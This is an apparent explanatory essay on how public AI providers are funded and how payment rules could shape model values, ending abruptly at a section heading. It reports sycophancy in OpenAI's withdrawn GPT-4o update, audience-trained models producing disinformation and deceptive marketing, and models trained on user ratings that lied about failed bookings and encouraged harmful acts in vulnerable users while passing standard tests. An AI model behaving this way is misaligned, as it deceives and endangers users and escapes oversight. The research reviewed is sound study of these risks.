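# How funding formulas for public AI providers shape the values their models acquire

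## What is a public AI provider, and who pays for one?

A public AI provider is an organisation that builds or serves AI models for a public purpose and is publicly owned, publicly funded or non-profit. Most of the AI models that people use come from companies, which pay for them out of investment, subscriptions and sales. A smaller number come from public providers such as universities, government research centres and non-profit institutes. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre build Apertus, the state supercomputing centre in Barcelona builds the ALIA family of models, and AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia.

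Public AI providers need income, and the rule that sets it may affect what they build. A provider paid for each question has a reason to want more questions, and one funded by a grant has a reason to deliver whatever the grant requires. It is much less clear whether these incentives change what a model says, recommends and refuses. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by funding one provider under two different rules and comparing the resulting models. Any effect of funding therefore has to be inferred from training experiments, the record of public broadcasters and other public services, and tests of current public models.

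### Ownership, payment, governance and openness

People may call an AI provider "public" because of who owns it, who pays for it, who governs it, or whether outsiders can inspect and reuse its models, and a provider can be public in some of these ways but not others. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, combines most of these into a six-step "gradient of publicness". Free software from a company, such as Meta's PyTorch, is on the lowest step. OLMo, a fully open model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is only on the fifth because it depends on commercial computing. ALIA is on the sixth because its data, models and computers are all public.

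*Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, groups "oversight, funding, and/or production" under public control. That is too coarse for questions about money, because in practice different public bodies can easily hold these roles. According to Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2026* (2026), a notice in Spain's official gazette, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center is a consortium of the Spanish state, the Catalan government and a university. It answers to the science ministry, and its budget forms part of the annual state budget. Yet project money for ALIA came from the ministry for digital transformation, which drew on the European Union's pandemic recovery fund. The ALIA team therefore has to meet the digital ministry's deadlines, even though the science ministry oversees the centre.

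Openness varies independently of all this. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) distinguishes open-source models from open-weight ones. Developers of open-source models such as Apertus and OLMo publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training code and information about the data, while developers of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama may publish little beyond the weights. Anyone can download Llama, but only Meta decides whether to release another version. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that with weights alone, researchers can observe a model's outputs but cannot fully work out the reasons for them. This makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour back to its funding, because the link between them depends on the choice of training data.

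The organisation that builds a model may also differ from the one that serves it to users. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to its business customers. The technology company Proton uses version 1.5 in its assistant Lumo. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* that this gives the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Current AI, an international partnership, runs an experimental chatbot on Apertus called Alpha Chat. Its designers chose not to let it pose as a person or encourage people to stay as long as possible. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* stresses that EPFL, the Lausanne institute that co-develops Apertus, neither operates Alpha Chat nor manages its users' data. Alpha Chat's answers therefore depend on two organisations, which have separate sources of income.

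### The parts of a funding formula

A funding formula is the rule that sets how much money a provider gets, from whom, for how long and on what conditions. It also has a base, which is the thing the money attaches to, such as a household, a query, a line in a budget or a finished milestone. Somebody has the power to change the formula. Two providers could receive the same sum from the same ministry and face quite different pressures if one gets a ten-year budget line and the other gets paid as it completes each task.

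One of ALIA's grants is unusually well documented. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026) publishes an amended agreement between the Barcelona centre and four universities. The digital ministry funds the work with €8,430,605.74 of European recovery money. The base for the funding is milestone 253 in the list Spain agreed with the EU, which commits Spain to finishing the work under its national AI strategy in June 2026. The funding period was extended to 30 June 2026. The conditions required the universities to account for their spending within ten days of the end of each quarter and submit a final audit. The ministry also refused to cover indirect costs, so the partners moved that money into salaries and subcontracting.

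The five partners can amend their agreement if all consent, but the new deadline came from the European Commission, which had advised governments to keep only measures they could be sure of finishing by 31 August 2026. The ministry rewrote its grant to fit.

One of the items due in June was an "alignment" corpus in all the languages of Spain, which the University of Jaén was to compile. Alignment data are the examples that shape how a finished model behaves, so this funding formula covers material from which a model gets its values. The milestone sets a completion date but doesn't prescribe any particular answers. A team with a fixed deadline might well assemble a different corpus from a team with more time, but that is a guess, and no one has compared the two.

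Singapore's arrangement looks looser. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from the country's media and technology regulator, describes a two-year, S$70 million programme that began in 2023 with money from the National Research Foundation. The programme covers two model families, SEA-LION and the speech-oriented MERaLiON. In February 2026 a member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked which performance metrics the government used to judge it. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, replied that local engineers had acquired skills and that organisations such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Indonesian company GoTo were using the models. The reply contains no numerical target, which presumably gives the developers more freedom than a dated milestone would but makes it harder for them to know what would earn the next grant.

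### How a model acquires its values

"Values" here means stable tendencies in what a model asserts, recommends, refuses and treats as important, and does not imply inner experience. Liip, a Zurich agency that tried Apertus in a tool for answering citizens' questions, told Swissinfo that version 1.5 is more likely to decline to answer when it lacks sufficient information. That tendency is a value, but an inability to solve an equation is not. Some behavior is harder to classify. Liip also found that Apertus trails commercial models in faithfulness, the degree to which the available sources support every part of an answer, which could reflect weak skills, a habit of filling gaps, or both.

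A model picks up its tendencies over several stages. In pretraining, or general text training, developers split a very large body of text into tokens (short pieces of text). The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct one slightly more probable. *Apertus* (2025), the launch announcement from EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, reports that the Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 40% of the data in languages other than English. The model learns the attitudes common in the text along with grammar and facts, so selecting the text is an early decision about values. The Apertus team removed personal data, "undesired content" and pages whose owners had opted out. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) explains that the Barcelona team gave the languages of Spain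 a 20% share.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning changes that by training the model on example prompts with suitable answers. The model also learns from these examples how long its answers should be, how blunt to be, and when to decline.

Preference training comes next. People, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers often train a separate model on these choices to score answers. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Some guide the comparisons with a published charter of principles for the model's behaviour, as the Apertus team does. This training rewards what raters like, which is not always what is true or useful. In Spain,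 the payer takes a direct interest in such work. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) reports that a public challenge promoted by its own AI department drew more than 1,000 people into improving the ALIA models.

In reinforcement learning on scored tasks, the model attempts a maths problem, a piece of code or a job with many steps, and a program checks the result, so no one has to compare answers. Training then makes whatever the checker counts as success more likely, including shortcuts it fails to catch.

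The system prompt comes last and involves no training. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and can rewrite in minutes. If an operator's income came to depend on how long people stay, it could adjust a public model's behavior without changing the weights or asking the university that built it.

Later stages of training do not erase the effects of earlier ones. Tan and colleagues note that developers make critical safety decisions while choosing data and pretraining, before any human feedback arrives. Some public providers build on models that have already been through these stages. SEA-LION builds on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and AI Singapore has also adapted Apertus. When the starting point is a company's model, Singapore's grant pays for the later stages, but another organisation supplied the data and money for pretraining.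 Any effect of Singapore's funding formula is therefore added to what the model had already learned.

### Who pays today

Public providers receive much of their income in kind, as time on a supercomputer, usually measured in GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Switzerland's supercomputing centre contributed more than 10 million GPU hours, and the supervisory board of the federal institutes added cash. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* puts the cash at CHF 20 million over four years. Competitive calls distribute further hours, and the third allocated 8.5 million to large projects, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Ai2 receives some support from industry, though not always for language models. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports a gift for a climate model, which is little evidence of how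 the institute pays for OLMo.

| Provider and model | Payers | Sum and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative: Apertus | ETH Board; national supercomputing centre; partners, chiefly Swisscom | CHF 20m for 2025–2028; over 10m GPU hours at the start | ETH Board; EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS |
| AI Singapore: SEA-LION | National Research Foundation | S$70m, shared with MERaLiON; two-year programme from 2023 | IMDA |
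| Barcelona Supercomputing Center: ALIA | Spain's digital ministry, with EU recovery money | €8.4m for language technology, to 30 June 2026; a separate €40.4m for supercomputing, language technology and business support | Boletín Oficial del Estado, resolutions of March and May 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM: models from 20 European institutions | EU's Digital Europe programme; EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body | Over 10m GPU hours on four machines | Tan and colleagues |
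| Ai2: OLMo | Unclear for OLMo; Google for a separate climate model | About $5m and $1.8m in cloud credits, for the climate model only | Bishop |
| Current AI: Alpha Chat | A global partnership founded in Paris in 2025 | "Mobilizing" $2.5bn over five years; sum in hand unclear | EPFL AI Center |

Public AI providers are funded mainly through research grants and allocated computing, and most of the cash has an end date. Two of those dates have passed. Singapore's two-year funding has nominally ended, and the country has since promised more than US$779 million by 2030, but The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* gives that figure for the whole field. In Spain, the larger sums now go to computers. EuroHPC is paying half of a €129 million upgrade to Barcelona's MareNostrum 5, which will add one section for training language models and another for running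 them, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026). Spain, Portugal and Turkey are paying the rest. In July, the Catalan government moved to add €14 million for the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's "AI factory", as Ara's *The Government approves injecting 14 million euros for the BSC* (2026) reports. A provider can therefore have a well-funded computer without knowing whether it can pay its staff next year.

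None of the six is funded by a licence fee, a compulsory charge on households or devices that the law earmarks for a public service. A licence fee for AI is still a proposal.

### The case for public AI, and the "BBC for AI"

One reason to pay for public AI is to reduce dependence on the few companies that control the leading models and the computers behind them. The OECD-hosted essay *Public AI* warns that without public infrastructure, schools and hospitals will have to use systems designed around commercial aims. Companies can also withdraw free products, and Tan and colleagues cite Alibaba's removal of the free version of its coding tool in April 2026. Some needs are too small to attract a large firm. Apertus includes Romansh and Swiss German, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS describe as among the languages underrepresented in earlier models. However, many public technology projects have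 run late or come under the influence of the interests they were meant to check. Tan and colleagues respond with the examples of GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, which show that public projects can succeed but don't establish that public AI will. Quality is also a problem. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus extensively, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. The case for public funding seems weakest for models that merely imitate commercial ones, and strongest for neglected languages, sensitive documents and protection against suppliers withdrawing products or changing their terms.

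The Public AI Inference Utility is a non-profit that serves Apertus and similar models using donated computing and foundation grants. Its *About us* page invites readers to imagine "a BBC for AI", and also offers public utilities and public libraries as comparisons. The three comparisons imply different funding formulas. British households pay for the BBC through a licence fee, utilities charge for metered use, and libraries depend on annual council funding.

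The BBC comparison is also imperfect in ways that affect funding. A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, so an extra viewer costs it next to nothing, and anyone who objects can point to what was broadcast. A model writes a new answer for each user, in private, using computing that someone has to buy. Economists would call the downloadable weights a public good, since one person's copy takes nothing from another's, but not the service of running them. Tan and colleagues suggest an older parallel, lighthouses funded by "light dues" from shipowners. They think AI may end up with something similar, in which case much will depend on who collects the dues.

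## How can a payment rule change what a model learns?

A funding formula affects a model only through the decisions of people at the provider. The formula determines what the provider is paid for, managers set goals in response, and researchers choose the training data, the raters, the rewards and the version to release. Suppose a ministry pays a provider for each active user. The director asks the team to attract more users, so the team starts training on users' thumbs-up ratings and releases the version that people return to most. As a result, the model becomes more agreeable. Each step is plausible, but the payment rule's influence can stop at any of them.

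### From the formula to the managers

A formula has to tie payment to something that can be checked, such as queries or a completion date. That measure may have little to do with how the model answers, so the formula can fail to influence what the model learns. A deadline like ALIA's, for example, encourages a team to hurry without giving it any reason to prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one.

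The chain often holds even when the formula covers only a small share of a provider's income, and Norwegian universities are good evidence of this. From 2006, Norway distributed some university funding according to publications. An article in an ordinary academic journal earned one point, an article in a leading journal earned three, and co-authors split the points. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014) put the share of funding at about 2 percent. The designers had stressed that nobody should use the points to judge individual researchers, but many managers did, monitoring individuals, setting targets per researcher and publishing comparisons of points. The financial incentive generally weakened on its way down through the institutions, but the evaluation still judged the overall pressure on researchers to be quite strong.

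*How incentives trickle down* (Aagaard, 2015) finds that Norway's minor national funding scheme was often tightly connected to local practice, though this varied a lot between institutions, fields and departments. The paper treats this as a puzzle because organisation theory would predict only a loose connection. *The missing link* (2019) concludes that university managers partly determine whether a national funding system is strong or weak. A researcher at a public AI provider may therefore be working to a target derived from a budget rule they have never seen. A director can prevent this by keeping the target out of the research team's goals. Universities are an imperfect guide, since a small AI team with a single funder probably has less room to ignore such a target than a tenured professor.

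Managers at AI companies already aim to raise usage metrics. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, writes that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success for ChatGPT. Gizmodo, citing the same newspaper, reports a goal set in October 2025 to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* quotes the company's defence that people return to a product because it is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, but people also come back for other reasons.

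### From the managers to the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a usage measure can affect a model's behaviour. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or candour. The company withdrew it within days. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the trial. According to The Decoder, this version outperformed the alternatives because users returned more often,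 and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so this account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't connect the update to revenue, so the case covers only the part of the chain that comes after the funding formula. But it does document staff choosing a reward and deciding to release the update based on user approval, despite the doubts of colleagues whose evidence was harder to quantify.

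Ratings may matter less than the example answers that a model learns from earlier, during instruction tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training, and used another model to label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When they tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, that probability barely changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. People mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and any effect on a model's views about immigration is unintended.

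Preference training on standard datasets usually changed these stances less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The researchers attribute the smaller changes to preferred and rejected answers that differ mainly in style. They then built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with one common method raised support on immigration by 53 points, while another method, which penalises departures from the starting model, had almost no effect.

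A payer's influence over the raters may therefore not change what the model learns if the raters only choose between two answers with the same opinion. A deadline could have more effect if it leads a team to use a ready-made instruction set instead of writing its own. But Bhatia and colleagues varied the datasets, not the deadlines, so the link to funding is an inference.

A payment rule can also fail to change what a model learns because the provider took its base model from somewhere else. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score answers during preference training. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest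 scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". For the 2026 paper, the team trained its own reward models on identical data and needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce this kind of gap between Gemma and Llama. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many comparisons.

SEA-LION builds on models from these same three companies. If Singapore changed its funding formula, the choice of starting model might still influence SEA-LION's values more than the new formula would. This is only a possibility, because Christian and colleagues mostly tested single words and trained only small models.

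### Selection, direction and anticipation

Funding can influence a model's values by determining which projects survive, by directing what staff work on, or by making staff anticipate what would displease a payer. These routes depend on different people knowing different things, so a safeguard against one may not work against another.

A payment rule can select for certain values even if no lab changes how it trains its models. Suppose five labs each train a model according to their own convictions, and a ministry renews funding for the two with the most users. If flattering models attract more users, the country ends up with flattering models even though every researcher acted in good faith. Hiding the rule from researchers would not prevent this. Selection can also happen inside one lab when managers keep whichever candidate version scored best in a user trial. Norway's formula had a mild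 selective effect because it moved some money from large universities to smaller institutions whose publication points were growing faster. Selection has little effect when a payer has only one candidate and does not intend to drop it.

Direction means that managers tell staff what to improve. It tends to leave records, such as written targets, instructions to raters, reward weights and release criteria, so it is the easiest route for an outsider to document. It fails if managers ignore the formula or if the team cannot change the relevant part of the model.

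Anticipation means that staff avoid whatever they think might anger the payer, without anyone asking them to. A team whose appropriation faces a spring vote might decide that its model should decline questions about the finance minister. This can happen without any usage metric, because staff only have to know who pays and guess what that payer dislikes. Keeping them from knowing who pays would therefore help. Economists have studied a similar problem in media capture, where governments or owners gain influence over news outlets.

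Evidence could distinguish the routes. Under selection, the mix of surviving models changes while each model stays much the same. Under direction, a model changes after its managers adopt a target. The effects of anticipation should appear mainly on subjects the payer cares about, and perhaps most strongly before a renewal decision.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when a payer (the principal) can't fully observe the effort of whoever does the work (the agent). Earlier models mostly gave the agent a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several, some harder to measure than others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and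 good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The critics have a point whenever the tasks compete for the same time and attention, because rewarding one task means that an hour spent on another involves giving up more pay. If the payer can't measure the neglected task, the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the measured task less.

The following numbers are an illustration, and nobody has estimated them for a real lab. A lab divides its effort between user approval, a, which the payer can measure, and candour, c, which the payer cannot. The effort costs the lab

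½(a² + c²) + 0.5ac.

The last term makes the tasks compete, since more work on approval raises the cost of each extra unit of candour. The lab values a unit of either at 1 for its own reasons, and it also receives a bonus b for each unit of approval. It therefore chooses a and c to maximise

(1 + b)a + c − ½(a² + c²) − 0.5ac.

At the best choice, one more unit of either task costs exactly what it brings in. This gives two equations, a + 0.5c = 1 + b and c + 0.5a = 1, whose solution is

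a = (0.5 + b)/0.75 and c = (0.5 − 0.5b)/0.75.

| Bonus b | Approval a | Candour c | Total a + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The bonus triples approval and raises total effort, but it reduces candour to zero. A payer who looked only at approval would think the bonus a great success, and anyone visiting the lab would see people working harder.

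A bonus can still benefit the payer even if it reduces candour. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. With these numbers, and leaving out risk, it equals the value the payer places on a unit of approval minus half the value they place on a unit of candour. A payer who values both at 1 does best with a bonus of 0.5, despite the lost candour. The best bonus falls to zero once the payer values candour twice as much as approval.

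The example rests on an unstated assumption that the lab wants candour for its own sake. If it valued approval at 1 and candour at nothing, it would choose a = 1 and c = 0 without any bonus. If it valued neither, a flat grant would produce no effort on either. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for fixed pay similarly assumes that people take some pleasure in working up to a limit and, within that limit, will do what the payer prefers. Under this assumption, they prove that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. Their example is a builder renovating a house, where the owner can check the completion date but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. A flat grant can therefore help a lab that already values candour to stay candid, but it doesn't give an indifferent lab a reason to become candid.

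The result also changes when work on one task makes the other easier. Suppose the lab builds a better tool for finding sources, which makes answers both more popular and more accurate. We can represent this by changing the last term of the cost to −0.5ac. With no bonus, the lab then chooses 2 units of each. A bonus of 0.5 raises approval to 2.67 and candour to 2.33, even though the payer still measures only approval. Whether work on approval makes candour harder or easier is a factual question about a given lab at a given time. Most of the disagreement over usage-based funding seems to me to depend on the answer.

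*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same theory to training, with the developer as the payer and the model as the worker. Training can evaluate only some of the qualities that matter in an answer. In the paper's formal model, an evaluated quality receives the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unevaluated one receives only (1 − λ)w. Here w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is the extent to which the model's behaviour follows the reward instead of the developer's real aims. If λ is 0.5 and both w and r are 1, the evaluated quality gets a weight of 1 and the unevaluated one gets 0.5. Sycophancy is one of the paper's examples. Raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, so the reward gives too much weight to satisfaction.

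Wang and Huang prove their result for a model with a fixed amount of effort and leave experiments to future work. They also accept that work on one quality can improve a related one that isn't evaluated, which reduces the distortion. For a public provider, the two problems can add up, because the payer rewards approval more than candour and the lab then trains with a reward that measures approval better than candour. A lab that cares about candour could counter this by testing for it during training.

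### Goodhart's law

Besides the multitask problem, in which effort moves away from unmeasured work, the measure itself can lose its connection to the goal once people start chasing it. This second problem is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when somebody tries to use it for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

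*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, the measure is only a rough guide to the goal, so choosing the top scorers also selects for whatever else raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, a person who consults a chatbot once a day probably finds it useful, but one who consults it fifty times a day may be in trouble.

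The causal form arises when the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The adversarial form is deliberate gaming, as when a provider paid per query makes its model spread one answer over three exchanges.

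The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how the measure goes wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, optimizing the measure is less useful than it looks but does little harm. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, better scores go with worse results among the highest scorers. By this reasoning, a usage metric would be most dangerous where a few people use a model compulsively and account for much of the measured usage.

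The Norwegian formula doesn't seem to have lowered the quality of research, as the popular version of the law predicts it would. Publication points rose by 82 percent between 2004 and 2012, and the number of researchers who published almost tripled. Funding for research also grew in those years, so the formula can't explain all of the increase. Aagaard and colleagues found that citation impact stayed fairly stable, and they found no evidence that researchers were slicing their results into more papers. The extra points for leading journals, which the designers had included to discourage weak papers, may have helped maintain quality. The evaluators still worried about job satisfaction and about younger researchers, whom the incentives might affect more in the long run.

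### What each formula predicts

A clean test would change only the formula, keeping the base model and the provider's total income the same. It would then compare the change in the model's answers with the change at a similar provider whose formula stayed the same. Keeping income the same matters because a richer provider can also afford better data and more raters. The predictions below are inferences from the theory, and they assume that managers notice the payment and that the provider controls the relevant stage of training.

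| Funding formula | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-use payment | Sycophancy and invitations to keep talking increase, especially where the provider has no test for candour | Usage rises and candour stays level or improves |
| Advertising | The model recommends advertisers' products over equally good rivals | Recommendations stay the same when the advertisers change |
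| Licence fee | Less sycophancy than under per-use payment, but more caution on subjects that could turn households against the fee | The model is as sycophantic as under per-use payment, or no more cautious than a similar model without a fee |
| Annual appropriation | The model criticises the current government less readily, particularly before a budget vote | It treats government and opposition alike, with no change around votes or elections |
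| Grant tied to milestones or test scores | The qualities that the payer names improve more than the rest | Unnamed qualities improve just as much |
| Long grant without performance conditions | The model stays close to its developers' own aims, whether or not those include candour | The model moves towards the payer's views, or towards whatever raises usage |

A model might remain just as candid after its provider switched to per-use payment. If the provider had set usage targets and trained on user ratings, the prediction would have failed. If its managers had never adopted a target and its researchers had carried on as before, the payment rule would not have changed training, and the result would not show what happens when a lab trains for usage. A useful study would therefore have to record the targets, datasets and release decisions along with the model's answers.

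## Does paying for usage make models flatter or mislead people?

Researchers have trained models directly on what an audience chose or liked, and a provider paid by usage might do the same. Not every provider would, so the results are closer to a bad case than to a forecast.

Models flatter people to some extent no matter who pays for them, so only any extra flattery that a funding formula causes should be attributed to it.

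### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who each picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the majority's favourite. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for false claims and other harms.

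Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

These percentages measure different things, however. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a model with "7.5% more engagement" won 57.5% of its contests against its untrained self. The increases in harm are relative to the starting rate, which was often tiny. Qwen's disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts. That is a serious change, but most posts were still accurate. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024.

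Two of the headline pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from a version of Llama that learned only from the audience's choices, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from a version that also learned from the audience's reasons. In the election pair, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The table below includes only results from the method that used the audience's reasons.

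| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
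| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Llama's social media posts are the exception, because they became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Llama had started with nearly five times Qwen's rate, so it may just have had more room to improve, but that is a guess. Qwen's sales pitches also don't fit well with the theory that deception simply comes with success, because they became more misleading while selling hardly any better.

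The effects also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles (such as age, sex, education and income), the models again became more persuasive and produced more populist rhetoric and misrepresentation. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing appeals to almost everyone, while disinformation may work by appealing to a particular worldview. If so, two public providers with the same funding formula could end up with different models because they serve different people.

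El and Zou also tested the descriptions on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the result with simulated customers, which suggests that the gain in persuasion was real. But participants only said which description made them more likely to buy. In one example, a trained model invented a silicone case for a sports watch, although the original product description never mentioned silicone. A buyer might complain or shop elsewhere next time. A formula that counts users over a whole year would capture some of that lost business, so it should penalise deception that users eventually discover. It would penalise flattery much less, because users may never recognise it as an error.

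### Ratings from people who are easy to please

A year earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported much worse behaviour from a model trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model, a version of Llama that had already been through safety training, talked to simulated users who rated its answers. Training then made well-rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within the first few rounds of this process.

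One task involved booking travel. The booking tool failed, the user couldn't see the failure, and admitting it tended to earn a bad rating. The model learned to tell people that their booking had gone through. In another, simulated users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs or becoming violent. They gave good ratings to answers that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them.

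Williams and colleagues found the therapy result even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate and the other 98% rated sensibly. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and treated everyone else appropriately. It distinguished the two groups using hints in the information it had about each person. In a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, and the provider's average scores would hardly change.

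Standard tests often missed the problem too. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. A ministry that paid for usage could therefore commission one of these tests and get a clean result for a harmful model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it did improve the models' scores on standard tests. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This behavior is harder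 to filter out because a sensible travel agent might say the same thing.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers picked tasks in which they expected trouble. They also wrote the users' bad rating habits into the prompts, and they describe one task as unrealistic. So the experiment can't show how many real people rate this way. It does show that a model can learn to identify such people during training, even when they are rare and no one at the lab intends it. Live users are also riskier judges than paid raters because a user may have just spent ten minutes describing their life to the model, which normally has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer.

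### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the nearest thing to a test on real users. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This is uncomfortably close to what Williams and colleagues had seen in simulation.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with answers people regret a week later, but it may not protect a user who has come to depend on the model's approval and would report being satisfied for months.

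The small trial before the release tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A usage-based funding formula would probably rely on similar numbers. The trial looked good, so a public funder paying on those numbers would have rewarded the update, at least until complaints began to drive people away. OpenAI reacted quickly. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old model on Monday.

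This episode is hard to turn into an estimate because OpenAI changed several things at once and had no test for sycophancy. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. A provider with a fixed grant could copy that rule with little effect on its income, but one paid by usage would lose income each time it blocked a launch.

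### How sycophantic models are anyway

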